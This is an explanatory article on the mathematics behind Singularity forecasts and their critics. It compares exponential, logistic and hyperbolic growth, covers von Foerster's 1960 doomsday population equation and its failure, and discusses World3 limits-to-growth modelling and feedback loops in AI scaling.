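# Critiques of Singularity forecasting: S-curves, exponentials and bell curves of technological progress

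## What Singularity forecasts claim, and four shapes of growth

The technological Singularity is a predicted period when technology changes so fast that life before it is no guide to life after it. Most forecasters who use the term expect machine intelligence to cause it, and most expect it within decades. Their critics usually dispute the growth curve behind the forecast. They argue that growth runs into limits, that it has already peaked, or that the forecaster measured something other than progress. Both sides fit a curve to past data and extend it, so much of the dispute is about which curve to use, and the mathematics of that choice is fairly simple.

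### Where the idea came from

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for the mathematician, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating technology seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity", a point in history after which people could no longer live in the ways they were used to. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without giving a date or a mechanism.

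The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

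In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) set out Good's argument as two premises: there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and if there is, AI far beyond that level will follow. The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence unless a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that the gains do not shrink. If each machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half as large as the one before, the machines will keep improving forever without passing a fixed level. Good's argument therefore gives the order in which the machines appear, but not the pace of improvement.

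According to Chalmers, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used the word in this sense in a 1983 opinion article. He popularized it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his range runs to the end of 2030. Once such intelligence arrived, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He saw four routes to it: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biology. His case for the first three relied on steady improvement in computer hardware.

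Vinge also described how he might be wrong, in a scenario that follows an S-curve. Designers would fail to automate the growing complexity of their work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the time as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

### Three meanings of one word

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, which fall into three main groups. *Accelerating change* is technological growth that is exponential or faster, with the economy and society changing alongside it. Von Neumann's remark and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns both fit here. A *prediction horizon* is a point past which nobody can forecast from present knowledge, which is what Vinge meant by discarding our models. An *intelligence explosion* is Good's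 loop of machines designing better machines. Authors, including Vinge, mix the three freely.

Sandberg notes that historical data can bear on accelerating change but can probably neither support nor refute the other two. Evidence that a long trend is slowing weakens the case for accelerating change, but it does not weaken the case for Good's loop unless the same limit also applies to machines that design machines. A steep historical curve, likewise, does not show that an explosion comes next. Superintelligence might not need acceleration at all. In one model Sandberg describes, human ability stays constant while machine ability rises linearly from a very low level. Observers barely notice the rise until machine ability crosses the narrow human range, and then it looks sudden.

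In one of the rarer meanings of the term, the Singularity is the inflection point of an S-curve, the moment when change is fastest and after which it slows down. Sandberg attributes this view to the forecaster Theodore Modis, among others.

People still use the term "singularity" inconsistently. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, an article for the magazine Fortune, collected a year of announcements. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic dated its start to the same year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in July that it had arrived, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Clark meant scientific progress too fast for people to follow. The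 founders of the payments company Stripe pointed to incorporations through its service, which more than doubled, and sign-ups, which rose by 50% in a year. But a one-year jump fits the early part of almost any growth curve, including one that is about to flatten.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let X be a measured quantity, such as the number of people, transistors or patents, and let t be time. Then dX/dt is the amount X gains per unit of time, and dividing it by X gives the percentage growth rate. Three rules for dX/dt produce three of the four shapes.

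| Shape | Rule | Formula | Percentage growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dX/dt = aX | X = X₀e^(at) | a, constant | 0.693/a, constant |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M) | X = M / (1 + (M/X₀ − 1)e^(−at)) | a(1 − X/M), falling towards zero | Lengthens; no more doublings from M/2 onwards |
| Hyperbolic | dX/dt = kX² | X = 1 / (k(T − t)) | kX, which equals 1/(T − t) | (T − t)/2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last |

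Here X₀ is the starting value, M is the ceiling, T is the date when the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, e is the constant 2.718…, and a and k set the speed.

In exponential growth, as with compound interest, each unit adds to the total at the same rate, however many units there are. Logistic growth multiplies that rate by 1 − X/M, where X is the current total and M is the ceiling. This factor is close to 1 while X is small and falls to zero when X reaches M. In hyperbolic growth, each unit adds to the total and makes all the others more productive, as when more inventors produce more inventions and every invention helps every inventor.

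The growth of anything that consumes resources must eventually slow. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as t³, which any exponential eventually overtakes. It is harder to tell whether the growth of knowledge must slow too. The number of useful facts about nature may be finite, in which case each discovery makes the next one harder and knowledge follows a logistic curve, or it may be so large that the limit has no practical effect. Most forecasters can accept that a limit exists, but they disagree about how high it is.

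To see how long the curves stay close, suppose all three start at 100 and initially grow by 2% a year, compounded continuously. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 500, so a must be 2.5%, because the brake initially reduces the growth rate to four-fifths of a. The hyperbola reaches infinity in year 50.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic | Yearly gain on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
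| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 149 | 146 | 167 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 182 | 173 | 250 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 223 | 202 | 500 | 3.0 |
| 49 | 266 | 230 | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 272 | 233 | infinite | 3.1 |
| 100 | 739 | 376 | no value | 2.3 |
| 150 | 2,009 | 457 | no value | 1.0 |
| 200 | 5,460 | 487 | no value | 0.3 |

After ten years, a measurement error of 3% would hide the differences between the curves. The hyperbola doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5 and again after another 6.25. The exponential doubles every 35 years. The logistic curve takes 39 years to double and 72 more to double again, and it never doubles a third time.

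A higher ceiling makes the S-curve even harder to detect. With M at 5,000 instead of 500, and the same start, the logistic curve reaches 268 in year 50, compared with 272 for the exponential. An S-curve fitted to early data can have almost any ceiling, and fitting an exponential to the same data does not show that growth has no ceiling.

### The bell curve of progress

The fourth shape, shown in the last column of the table, is the logistic curve's yearly gain, which rises, peaks and falls. Under the logistic rule, the gain is aX(1 − X/M), which is zero when X is zero and again when X reaches M. Its slope with respect to X is a(1 − 2X/M), which is zero at X = M/2, so the gain peaks at half the ceiling, where it equals aM/4. In the example, the peak is 3.125 units a year, at X = 250, a little after year 55. Plotted against time, the gain forms a symmetrical hump that resembles the bell curve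 of statistics, although the formula is different.

A bell curve in the rate of innovation is equivalent to an S-curve in the total number of innovations. A critic who gives a date for the peak therefore also implies a ceiling on the total, because half of all innovations will have been made by that date.

The same growth can accurately be called accelerating or slowing, depending on whether it is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Between years 0 and 50, the logistic curve's yearly gain rises by more than half, while its percentage growth rate falls from 2% to about 1.3%.

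### Linear and logarithmic plots

On an ordinary, or linear, plot, equal distances up the page stand for equal amounts. An exponential plotted this way looks flat for a long time and then seems to turn a corner. No point on the curve is special, so the corner is an effect of the scale and moves when the vertical axis is stretched.

A logarithmic plot gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much height as the step from 100 to 1,000. The steepness of the line shows the percentage growth rate. An exponential becomes a straight line, a logistic curve starts straight and bends towards the horizontal, and a hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical. The logarithmic plot is therefore the natural first test of a growth claim, but it also makes forecast errors look small. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, a prediction that is wrong by a factor of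 two misses by 3% of the height.

A sharper check for a hyperbola is to plot 1/X on a linear scale, which gives a straight line that slopes down to zero at the date T.

### What it takes to reach infinity

An exponential has a finite value at every date, because each doubling takes the same time and infinitely many would take forever. A finite-time singularity, where a formula reaches infinity at a definite date, requires doubling times that shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Chalmers gives an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. In his example, computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Yudkowsky's essay put the Singularity in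 2021, and he later marked the essay obsolete.

Sandberg writes the general rule as dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ sets how strongly growth depends on the current level of X. Growth is exponential when φ = 1 and slower than exponential when φ is below 1. When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic in the broad sense, and X reaches infinity at a finite date.

The date of the singularity depends heavily on how far φ is above 1. If growth starts at 2% a year, X becomes infinite after 1/(0.02(φ − 1)) years, which is 50 years for φ = 2, 500 years for φ = 1.1, and 50,000 years for φ = 1.001. Growth that is faster than exponential does not always become infinite in finite time. A table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists borderline cases. Growth at the rate X log X produces a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential, which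 stays finite at every date, while growth at the rate X(log X)² becomes infinite in finite time. An upward bend on a logarithmic plot therefore does not by itself establish a finite-time singularity, which needs hyperbolic growth or something very close to it.

Some economists reject such equations because nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg disagrees, observing that equations of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as a sign of where the theory stops applying. A growth model may fit well for centuries and fail only near the end. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpret their own critical date, 2052 give or take ten years, as a change of regime that real-world limits would smooth out. This defence is reasonable, but if the formula must fail before T, then T is only the latest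 date at which it could still hold, and the formula cannot be used to predict what happens instead.

Growth may follow an S-curve. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before the singular date, though nobody knows when they will start to limit AI systems that do AI research. They also note that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid AI take-off, including exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

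### Four questions for any forecast

Readers can start checking a Singularity forecast, or a critic's rival forecast, by asking what the forecaster measured. Genewein and colleagues show that if each equal gain in an AI system's ability takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for the previous gain, then exponential growth in computation produces only linear growth in ability. In that case, a chart of either one will mislead readers about the other.

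Readers can also check which curve the forecaster fitted, over what period, and whether another would have fitted as well. They can then check whether the forecast gives a cause for the curve, since without one there is no reason to expect the next point to lie on it. If the forecast states a cause, such as machines that design machines or a shrinking stock of undiscovered facts, people can look for that cause separately.

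The last question is whether the forecast matched what happened. This can be checked only if the forecast includes a date and a quantity, and "the Singularity is near" has neither. Critics who predict a ceiling also need to say how high it is and when progress will reach it.

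## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, an article in Science, that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has now passed. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and Heinz von Foerster was also a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Although the article was about human population, the growth it described depended on technology, and writers on the Singularity have since used the same equation.

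### Why people might not multiply like fruit flies

The article starts from the exponential rule, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the population and *a* is the yearly surplus of births over deaths per head. Ecologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This produces the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

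Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that humans were an exception, because they can communicate. Animals that cannot do so compete with one another. People can form coalitions, and in the end the whole species may act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, in which case a rises with N. The authors tried the rule a = a₀N^(1/k), with two constants to be found from the data. Solving the equation gives

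N = K / (T − t)^k

where K combines the constants and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. With k = 1 this is the simple hyperbola, whose yearly increase is proportional to N².

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot called their assumption about technology the principle of "adequate technology". They argued that humanity had been through several technological revolutions in two thousand years and had always found a way to feed itself, and they saw no reason for that to stop within three more generations. Hunger would therefore not slow growth, and their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

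### The fit, the error and the birthday

The authors found 24 estimates of world population that looked independent of one another, running from the time of Christ to 1958, though they left the year 1958 out of the calculation. They then chose the constants by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

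with t in calendar years. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

The fitted date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years. The decimal .87 covers roughly 12 to 16 November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of the exact day in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The stated error runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, so the forecast window has more than five years left. But the error only describes how precisely the data determine the date if population follows the curve, and population stopped following it decades ago.

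To show that their method was dependable, the authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, which is correct in calendar time but misleading as a measure of population growth. The formula's population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the next 69 years, so nearly all the growth in the forecast lay outside the data.

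They had also run the formula backwards, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They attributed this to an assumption about communication that loses its meaning in the remote past, but did not look for a similar breakdown in the near future.

### How the formula did

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, in billions of people. The last column is a simple baseline that extends the UN figure for 1960 at the 1950s growth rate of 1.9% a year.

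| Year | Doomsday formula | UN estimate | Formula's error | Constant 1.9% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% | 6.5 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +55% | 7.8 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237% | 9.4 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), calls the predictions remarkably accurate until around 1993, when population began to fall behind them. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead of the predictions in 1994, halfway to the date. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the curves of actual and predicted population crossed at about that time.

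However, the good record is weak evidence for the hyperbola. Constant growth at 1.9% predicted population more accurately in every row of the table, and was almost exactly right in 1990. Between 1960 and 1990, the formula's growth rate climbs from 1.5% to 2.7%, averaging 2.0%, while the real rate rose and then fell, averaging 1.9%. The totals agreed for thirty years because these averages were close, even though the acceleration that made the forecast remarkable had already ended.

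Under the formula, each doubling takes 50.3% of the time remaining before T. Starting from 1960, the first doubling takes 34 years and the next three take 17, 8 and 4. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. According to Hart (2026) in *News just in*, population actually reached one billion in 1805, two billion in 1926, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. Those doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years, whereas the last would have taken about 27 under the formula.

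Anyone who had checked the hyperbola by plotting 1/N could have noticed the change much earlier. A line through the UN figures for 1960 and 1970 reaches zero, the point of infinite population, in about 2014, before the predicted doomsday in 2026. The line reaches zero in 2029 if drawn through the figures for 1970 and 1980, in about 2040 for 1980 and 1990, and in 2101 for 2010 and 2020. By 1990 the implied date was already moving later by more than a year every year, although the equation's population forecast was still within 6% of the actual figure.

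A month before the predicted date, the formula gave a population of about two trillion. The actual population was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

### More people, more inventions

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a fuller mechanism than the coalition idea. He supposed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology, A, then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, N: dA/dt = gAN, where g is a constant. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that people raise more children whenever they have more than they need to live on. Population therefore always grows to the largest number that current technology can support. It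 rises in step with A, so its percentage growth rate is also proportional to N, and its yearly increase is proportional to N².

Kremer checked this against estimates reaching back a million years, and found that the growth rate did rise roughly in proportion to population over most of that time. He also tested the idea without fitting a curve, by comparing four regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have advanced fastest. When contact resumed around 1500, population density and technology did follow the order of size, with Eurasia and Africa first and Tasmania last. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

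The long-run curve is also less certain than it looks. Nobody counted the world's population before modern times, so the early figures are reconstructions. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes similar data with a few successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing far faster than the one before. Over a long period, such a sequence resembles a hyperbola, but it does not imply that growth speeds up steadily between transitions.

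Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, reduced the loop to two equations with his colleagues Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina in *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* (2006):

dN/dt = aSN
dS/dt = bSN

Here S is what each person produces beyond subsistence, and a and b are constants. A surplus lets population grow, and a larger population improves technology, which raises the surplus. Dividing one equation by the other shows that S rises in proportion to N, so the population's growth rate is again proportional to N². The total surplus, S times N, is also proportional to N², so the economy should grow even faster than the population. The three fitted a curve of this kind to world output up to 1973, and it reached infinity in 2005.

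They knew by then that both curves had failed, and they extended the model to explain why. In the longer version, the equation for population becomes dN/dt = aSN(1 − L), where L is the literate share of the population. Literacy spreads as the surplus grows, educated women have fewer children, and growth stops when L reaches 1. Kremer similarly let population growth fall once incomes are high. These additions are plausible, but they came decades after growth had peaked, so reproducing the slowdown does not count as forecasting it.

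### The variable the equation lacked

Population growth reached its highest rate in the 1960s, just after the article came out, and then births fell. According to Hart, the world had 32 births a year for every 1,000 people in 1960, and women had five children on average. Those figures are now 16 and 2.2. Hart cites projections in which the population peaks at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century and then probably declines. An S-curve does not describe that path either, because a logistic curve like the one Theodore Modis fitted to world population can level off but never turn down.

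In the 1960 equation, the surplus of births over deaths depends only on the population, N, and always rises with it. Fertility is not a separate quantity, so the equation could not represent people who could afford more children but chose to have fewer. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for that possibility. The criticism is fair to the equation but less fair to the article, which ends by discussing what would happen if people limited their families.

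Fewer births explain why population growth did not keep accelerating, but it is harder to explain why technological progress did not. In Kremer's simplest version, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, not to how fast that number is growing. Eight billion people should therefore improve it more than two and a half times as fast as three billion did in 1960. Yet world output per person grew faster in the 1960s than in the 2010s. Something else must have weakened the feedback between population and technology, and one candidate is that inventions become harder to make as they accumulate. If so, a steady pace of invention needs an ever-growing number of inventors, and slower population growth would slow technology after all.

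The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, built a broader argument on this link. Alexander argues that for most of history, better technology meant more food, more people and so more minds to improve it further. The Industrial Revolution partly made up for slower population growth by putting machines to work, but machines did not do research. Once more wealth no longer led to more people, it no longer produced researchers at the old rate, and hyperbolic growth ended. Alexander adds that AI might restart it, because money could then buy researchers directly.

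Population history can support this argument's claims about the past, within the limits of the data, but it has little bearing on those about AI. Whether the loop restarts would depend on how much research each unit of money buys and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, neither of which can be inferred from a population curve.

### Whether the authors meant it

As the date approached, several writers asked whether the forecast had been serious. MacEachern told Gibbs that the authors probably did not believe humanity would end that day, and that the theatrical presentation made people remember the mathematics. The economist Javier Birchenall published a reassessment in Science itself, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall credits the 1960 article for its modelling and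 early successes and records its failure, but overlooks that it was tongue-in-cheek.

Luis Rocha, a complex systems researcher who knew von Foerster and discussed the article with him, says it had two aims. One was to show that models with fixed rules are hopeless for a system that can adapt. The other was to persuade people to control population growth through what Rocha calls a "people-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, before the planet's finite resources limited it. Rocha also writes that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to produce such a regulator.

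The article's text supports the warning better than the expectation. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and its final section proposes a "peoplo-stat" [sic]. The authors wrote that keeping the population steady would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to an average family of slightly more than two children. They argued that humanity could control its population without waiting for an outside force, but thought that setting up the mechanism would be "extraordinarily difficult". They did not predict that anyone would manage it.

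Not everyone at the time took the article as a joke. Time magazine wrote that von Foerster was warning of extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations" rather than as a mystic would. In March 1961 Science published eleven pages of letters about the article (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961, *Doomsday*), including contributions from von Foerster and his two co-authors. Some of the claims were plainly meant seriously. Von Foerster and his co-authors had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding a growing population, and so far that forecast has held up much better than the date. DeGeurin judges that human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed, though Hart notes that more than 783 million people still suffer from hunger while households and businesses throw away a billion meals a day.

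If the article was a warning, the absence of a disaster does not count against it, because people who heed a warning avoid what it describes. The fall in births closely matches the remedy, since the birth rate has halved and the average woman has 2.2 children. But there is no sign that the article caused this. Most of the fall came from couples' own decisions, although some governments, above all China's, used coercion to speed it up.

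The 1960 paper argued that finding a way to hold population steady, as a thermostat holds temperature, mattered more than the level at which it settled. No such means has appeared. In South Korea, Japan and much of western Europe, DeGeurin reports, demographers now worry about too few births, and the world total is projected to fall after it peaks.

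## World3 and system dynamics models of growth limits

The only feedback in the 1960 population equation was that a larger population had a higher growth rate. System dynamics is a modelling method that combines many feedbacks, including ones that slow growth. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it from control theory, first to explain why companies hire and lay off workers in waves. Its best-known product is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that population and industry would probably outgrow the planet's capacity within a hundred years and then decline sharply. Researchers have recently applied the same method to AI.

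### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as a population or the pollution in a lake. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, such as births or deaths. A stock's new level is its old level plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. Flows also depend on stocks. More people have more children, which is a reinforcing loop, and crowding may raise the death rate, which is a balancing loop. With a delay, a flow responds to an earlier level of a stock, because effects take time to appear and people take time to react.

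Delays can turn an S-curve into something quite different. Suppose X starts at 10, would grow by 50% a year without limits, and has a ceiling of 100. With instant feedback, the rule is

X(t+1) = X(t) + 0.5·X(t)·(1 − X(t)/100)

and X follows an S-curve. If growth responds to the level of two years earlier, the rule becomes

X(t+1) = X(t) + 0.5·X(t)·(1 − X(t−2)/100)

and X passes the ceiling before growth stops. In a harsher version, overshoot also damages the ceiling, as when a fishing fleet catches so many fish that the population cannot recover. The last column of the table keeps the two-year delay and lowers the ceiling each year by a quarter of the amount by which X exceeds it.

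| Year | Instant feedback | Two-year delay | Delay and eroding ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
| 7 | 75 | 105 | 105 |
| 9 | 91 | 137 | 136 |
| 11 | 97 | 117 | 92 |
| 14 | 100 | 73 | 19 |
| 20 | 100 | 119 | 78 |

(Both delayed versions assume that X stood at 10 for the two years before the start.)

With the delay alone, X oscillates around 100 and gradually settles there. If the unlimited growth rate were above about 62% instead of 50%, the oscillations would continue indefinitely. With an eroding ceiling, X loses six-sevenths of its value in five years. But the three versions are almost identical in year 3, so an overshoot is no easier to detect from early data than a ceiling.

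### How World3 works

The Club of Rome, an informal group looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems, sponsored World3. Forrester had sketched an earlier model, World2, on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting, and his former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built World3. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), World3 has about 150 equations, of which 12 describe stocks, 21 describe flows, and the rest carry information between them. The model also needs more than 400 constants and starting values.

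World3 models five sectors: population, industrial capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, trace the model's growth to two reinforcing loops. Children become parents after 15 to 30 years, and factories produce goods that pay for more factories. Limits in the other sectors work against both loops. Farmland is finite, and the stock of non-renewable resources can only fall. As it falls, industry must put more of its capital into extraction, leaving less for new factories and farming. Pollution harms health and harvests, but only after a delay.

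In the standard run, which continues past trends without major policy changes, growth lasts until resources become scarce. According to the website Resilience, industrial output starts to decline in the mid-2020s and population about ten years later. Doubling the initial resources lets industry grow larger, but pollution still causes a collapse a few decades later. With better technology for recycling, pollution control and farming as well, population levels off and declines only towards the end of the century, when the cost of this technology strains industry. The model reaches a lasting balance only if people also choose to limit population and production.

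Many of the modellers' choices had no obvious right answer. Life expectancy, for example, depends on health services, food, pollution and crowding. The team multiplied the four effects together and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. According to American Scientist, they could also have added the effects, which can give very different results.

### How the runs compare with the data

Graham Turner compared the 1972 runs with thirty years of data, and later with forty, and found the standard run closest both times. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) used a later version of the model and data up to 2020, and found that the run with doubled resources and the run with better technology fitted best. Growth halts within about a decade in both, but only the run with doubled resources collapses. The run that reaches a lasting balance fitted worst, although the differences were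 rarely large.

Those small differences weaken the test, because the runs rise similarly and diverge mainly afterwards, like the columns of the table above. A good match since 1970 therefore supports the growth loops, which few people dispute, but gives little evidence about the collapse.

Nebel and colleagues also adjusted the model, using a computer to vary 35 constants one at a time, over many rounds, to bring the output closer to eight data sets. The table gives the typical gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data, so lower values mean a closer fit.

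| Sector | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
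| Weighted total | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The total error fell by 18%, but the fit for human welfare, food and resources was worse than in the standard run. For food, the comparison uses yearly percentage changes, so a score above 1 means the typical error was larger than the average change. Some of the new constants are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. Adjusting so many constants can improve the fit without making the model more realistic.

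In the recalibrated model, resource shortages cause a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and their industrial data showed slower growth but no downturn. *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, a later blog post, added vehicle production figures. As of 2025, production had not followed the model's decline, although the predicted period for the collapse runs until 2030.

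The 1992 update of *The Limits to Growth* allows a cleaner test, because some of its dates have passed. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) reports that in the update's baseline run, food production per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades, while industrial output per person peaks around 2010. Neither happened. The World3 modelers have always maintained that their runs are not predictions, but the original book stated that growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest" without major change.

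### The critics and the modellers' replies

The Yale economist William Nordhaus began his criticism two decades earlier with *World dynamics* (1973), in which he attacked Forrester's World2 for "measurement without data". The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the models, quotes the main charge in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018): "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". As evidence, Nordhaus plotted birth rates against income for several countries, and the points did not match the curve Forrester had assumed.

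Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that the curve showed the effect of income alone, with food, crowding and pollution held constant, whereas in real countries all of these change together. When they ran the complete model, its birth rates broadly followed the historical pattern. This answers the objection about birth rates but does not show that the constants that produce the collapse came from data.

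Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. According to *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025), the Sussex group argued that the MIT team had chosen pessimistic values, and that small changes to a few of them could turn collapse into growth. Starting the model in 1850, for example, shifted the collapse by twenty years. Defenders answer that changing the starting date requires refitting the other constants to history. That is fair, but the recalibration shows that history determines those constants only loosely.

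The Sussex group also argued that technical and social progress could overcome natural limits or keep postponing them. Nordhaus later put this argument into a formula. With typical values for the importance of labour, capital, land and resources, income per person grows at the rate

g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

where h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth and μ is the share of the remaining resources that the economy uses each year. Nordhaus set n at 1% and μ at 0.5%. Without technical progress, income per person then shrinks by about 0.3% a year. Progress of 0.25% a year is enough to stop the decline, and the historical rate in rich countries has been 1% to 2%. At 1%, income per person grows by about 0.9% a year.

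The modellers also ran scenarios with better technology, but Nordhaus objected that these changed the limits only once, for example by doubling resources. Exponential growth reaches a doubled limit only one doubling time later. If technology raises the limit every year, growth may never reach it. The dispute therefore depends on whether technology keeps raising the limits faster than demand grows.

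Nordhaus's formula also makes a convenient assumption, that resources account for a tenth of output however scarce they become, so the economy can always find substitutes. Nordhaus acknowledged that if an essential resource has no adequate substitute and technology does not improve, output must eventually fall as fast as the supply of that resource. He concluded that which case applies is an empirical question that no model can settle alone.

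Unlike a fitted curve, however, World3 specifies causes that people can check separately, such as the cost of extracting ore, and shows how growth can overshoot instead of levelling off. Even Nordhaus, in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, credited the MIT team with making explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression. But predicting the date of the peak requires accurate values for the ceilings, the delays and the pace of technical progress. For an economy growing at 2% a year, a twofold error in the ceiling alone moves the date by about 35 years.

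### The loops behind AI growth

Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) used the same kind of diagram in *Limits to AI Growth* to explain why AI companies keep building larger models, combining technical, economic, ecological and social causes.

| Perspective | Chain of causes | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, economic | Larger models → better results → more investment → larger models | Reinforcing |
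| Economic | Hype → competition → investment → more hype | Reinforcing |
| Economic | Investment → hype → more investment | Reinforcing |
| Technical, economic | Better results → hype → investment → larger models | Reinforcing |
| Technical, economic | Investment → more data centres and chips → larger models | Reinforcing |
| Technical | Larger models → more hardware → larger models | Reinforcing |
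| Technical | Larger models → less room to scale further → slower scaling | Balancing |
| Ecological | Models and hardware → emissions and resource use → environmental damage, less energy and water | None |
| Social | Investment → concentrated power → social harms → less public acceptance | None |

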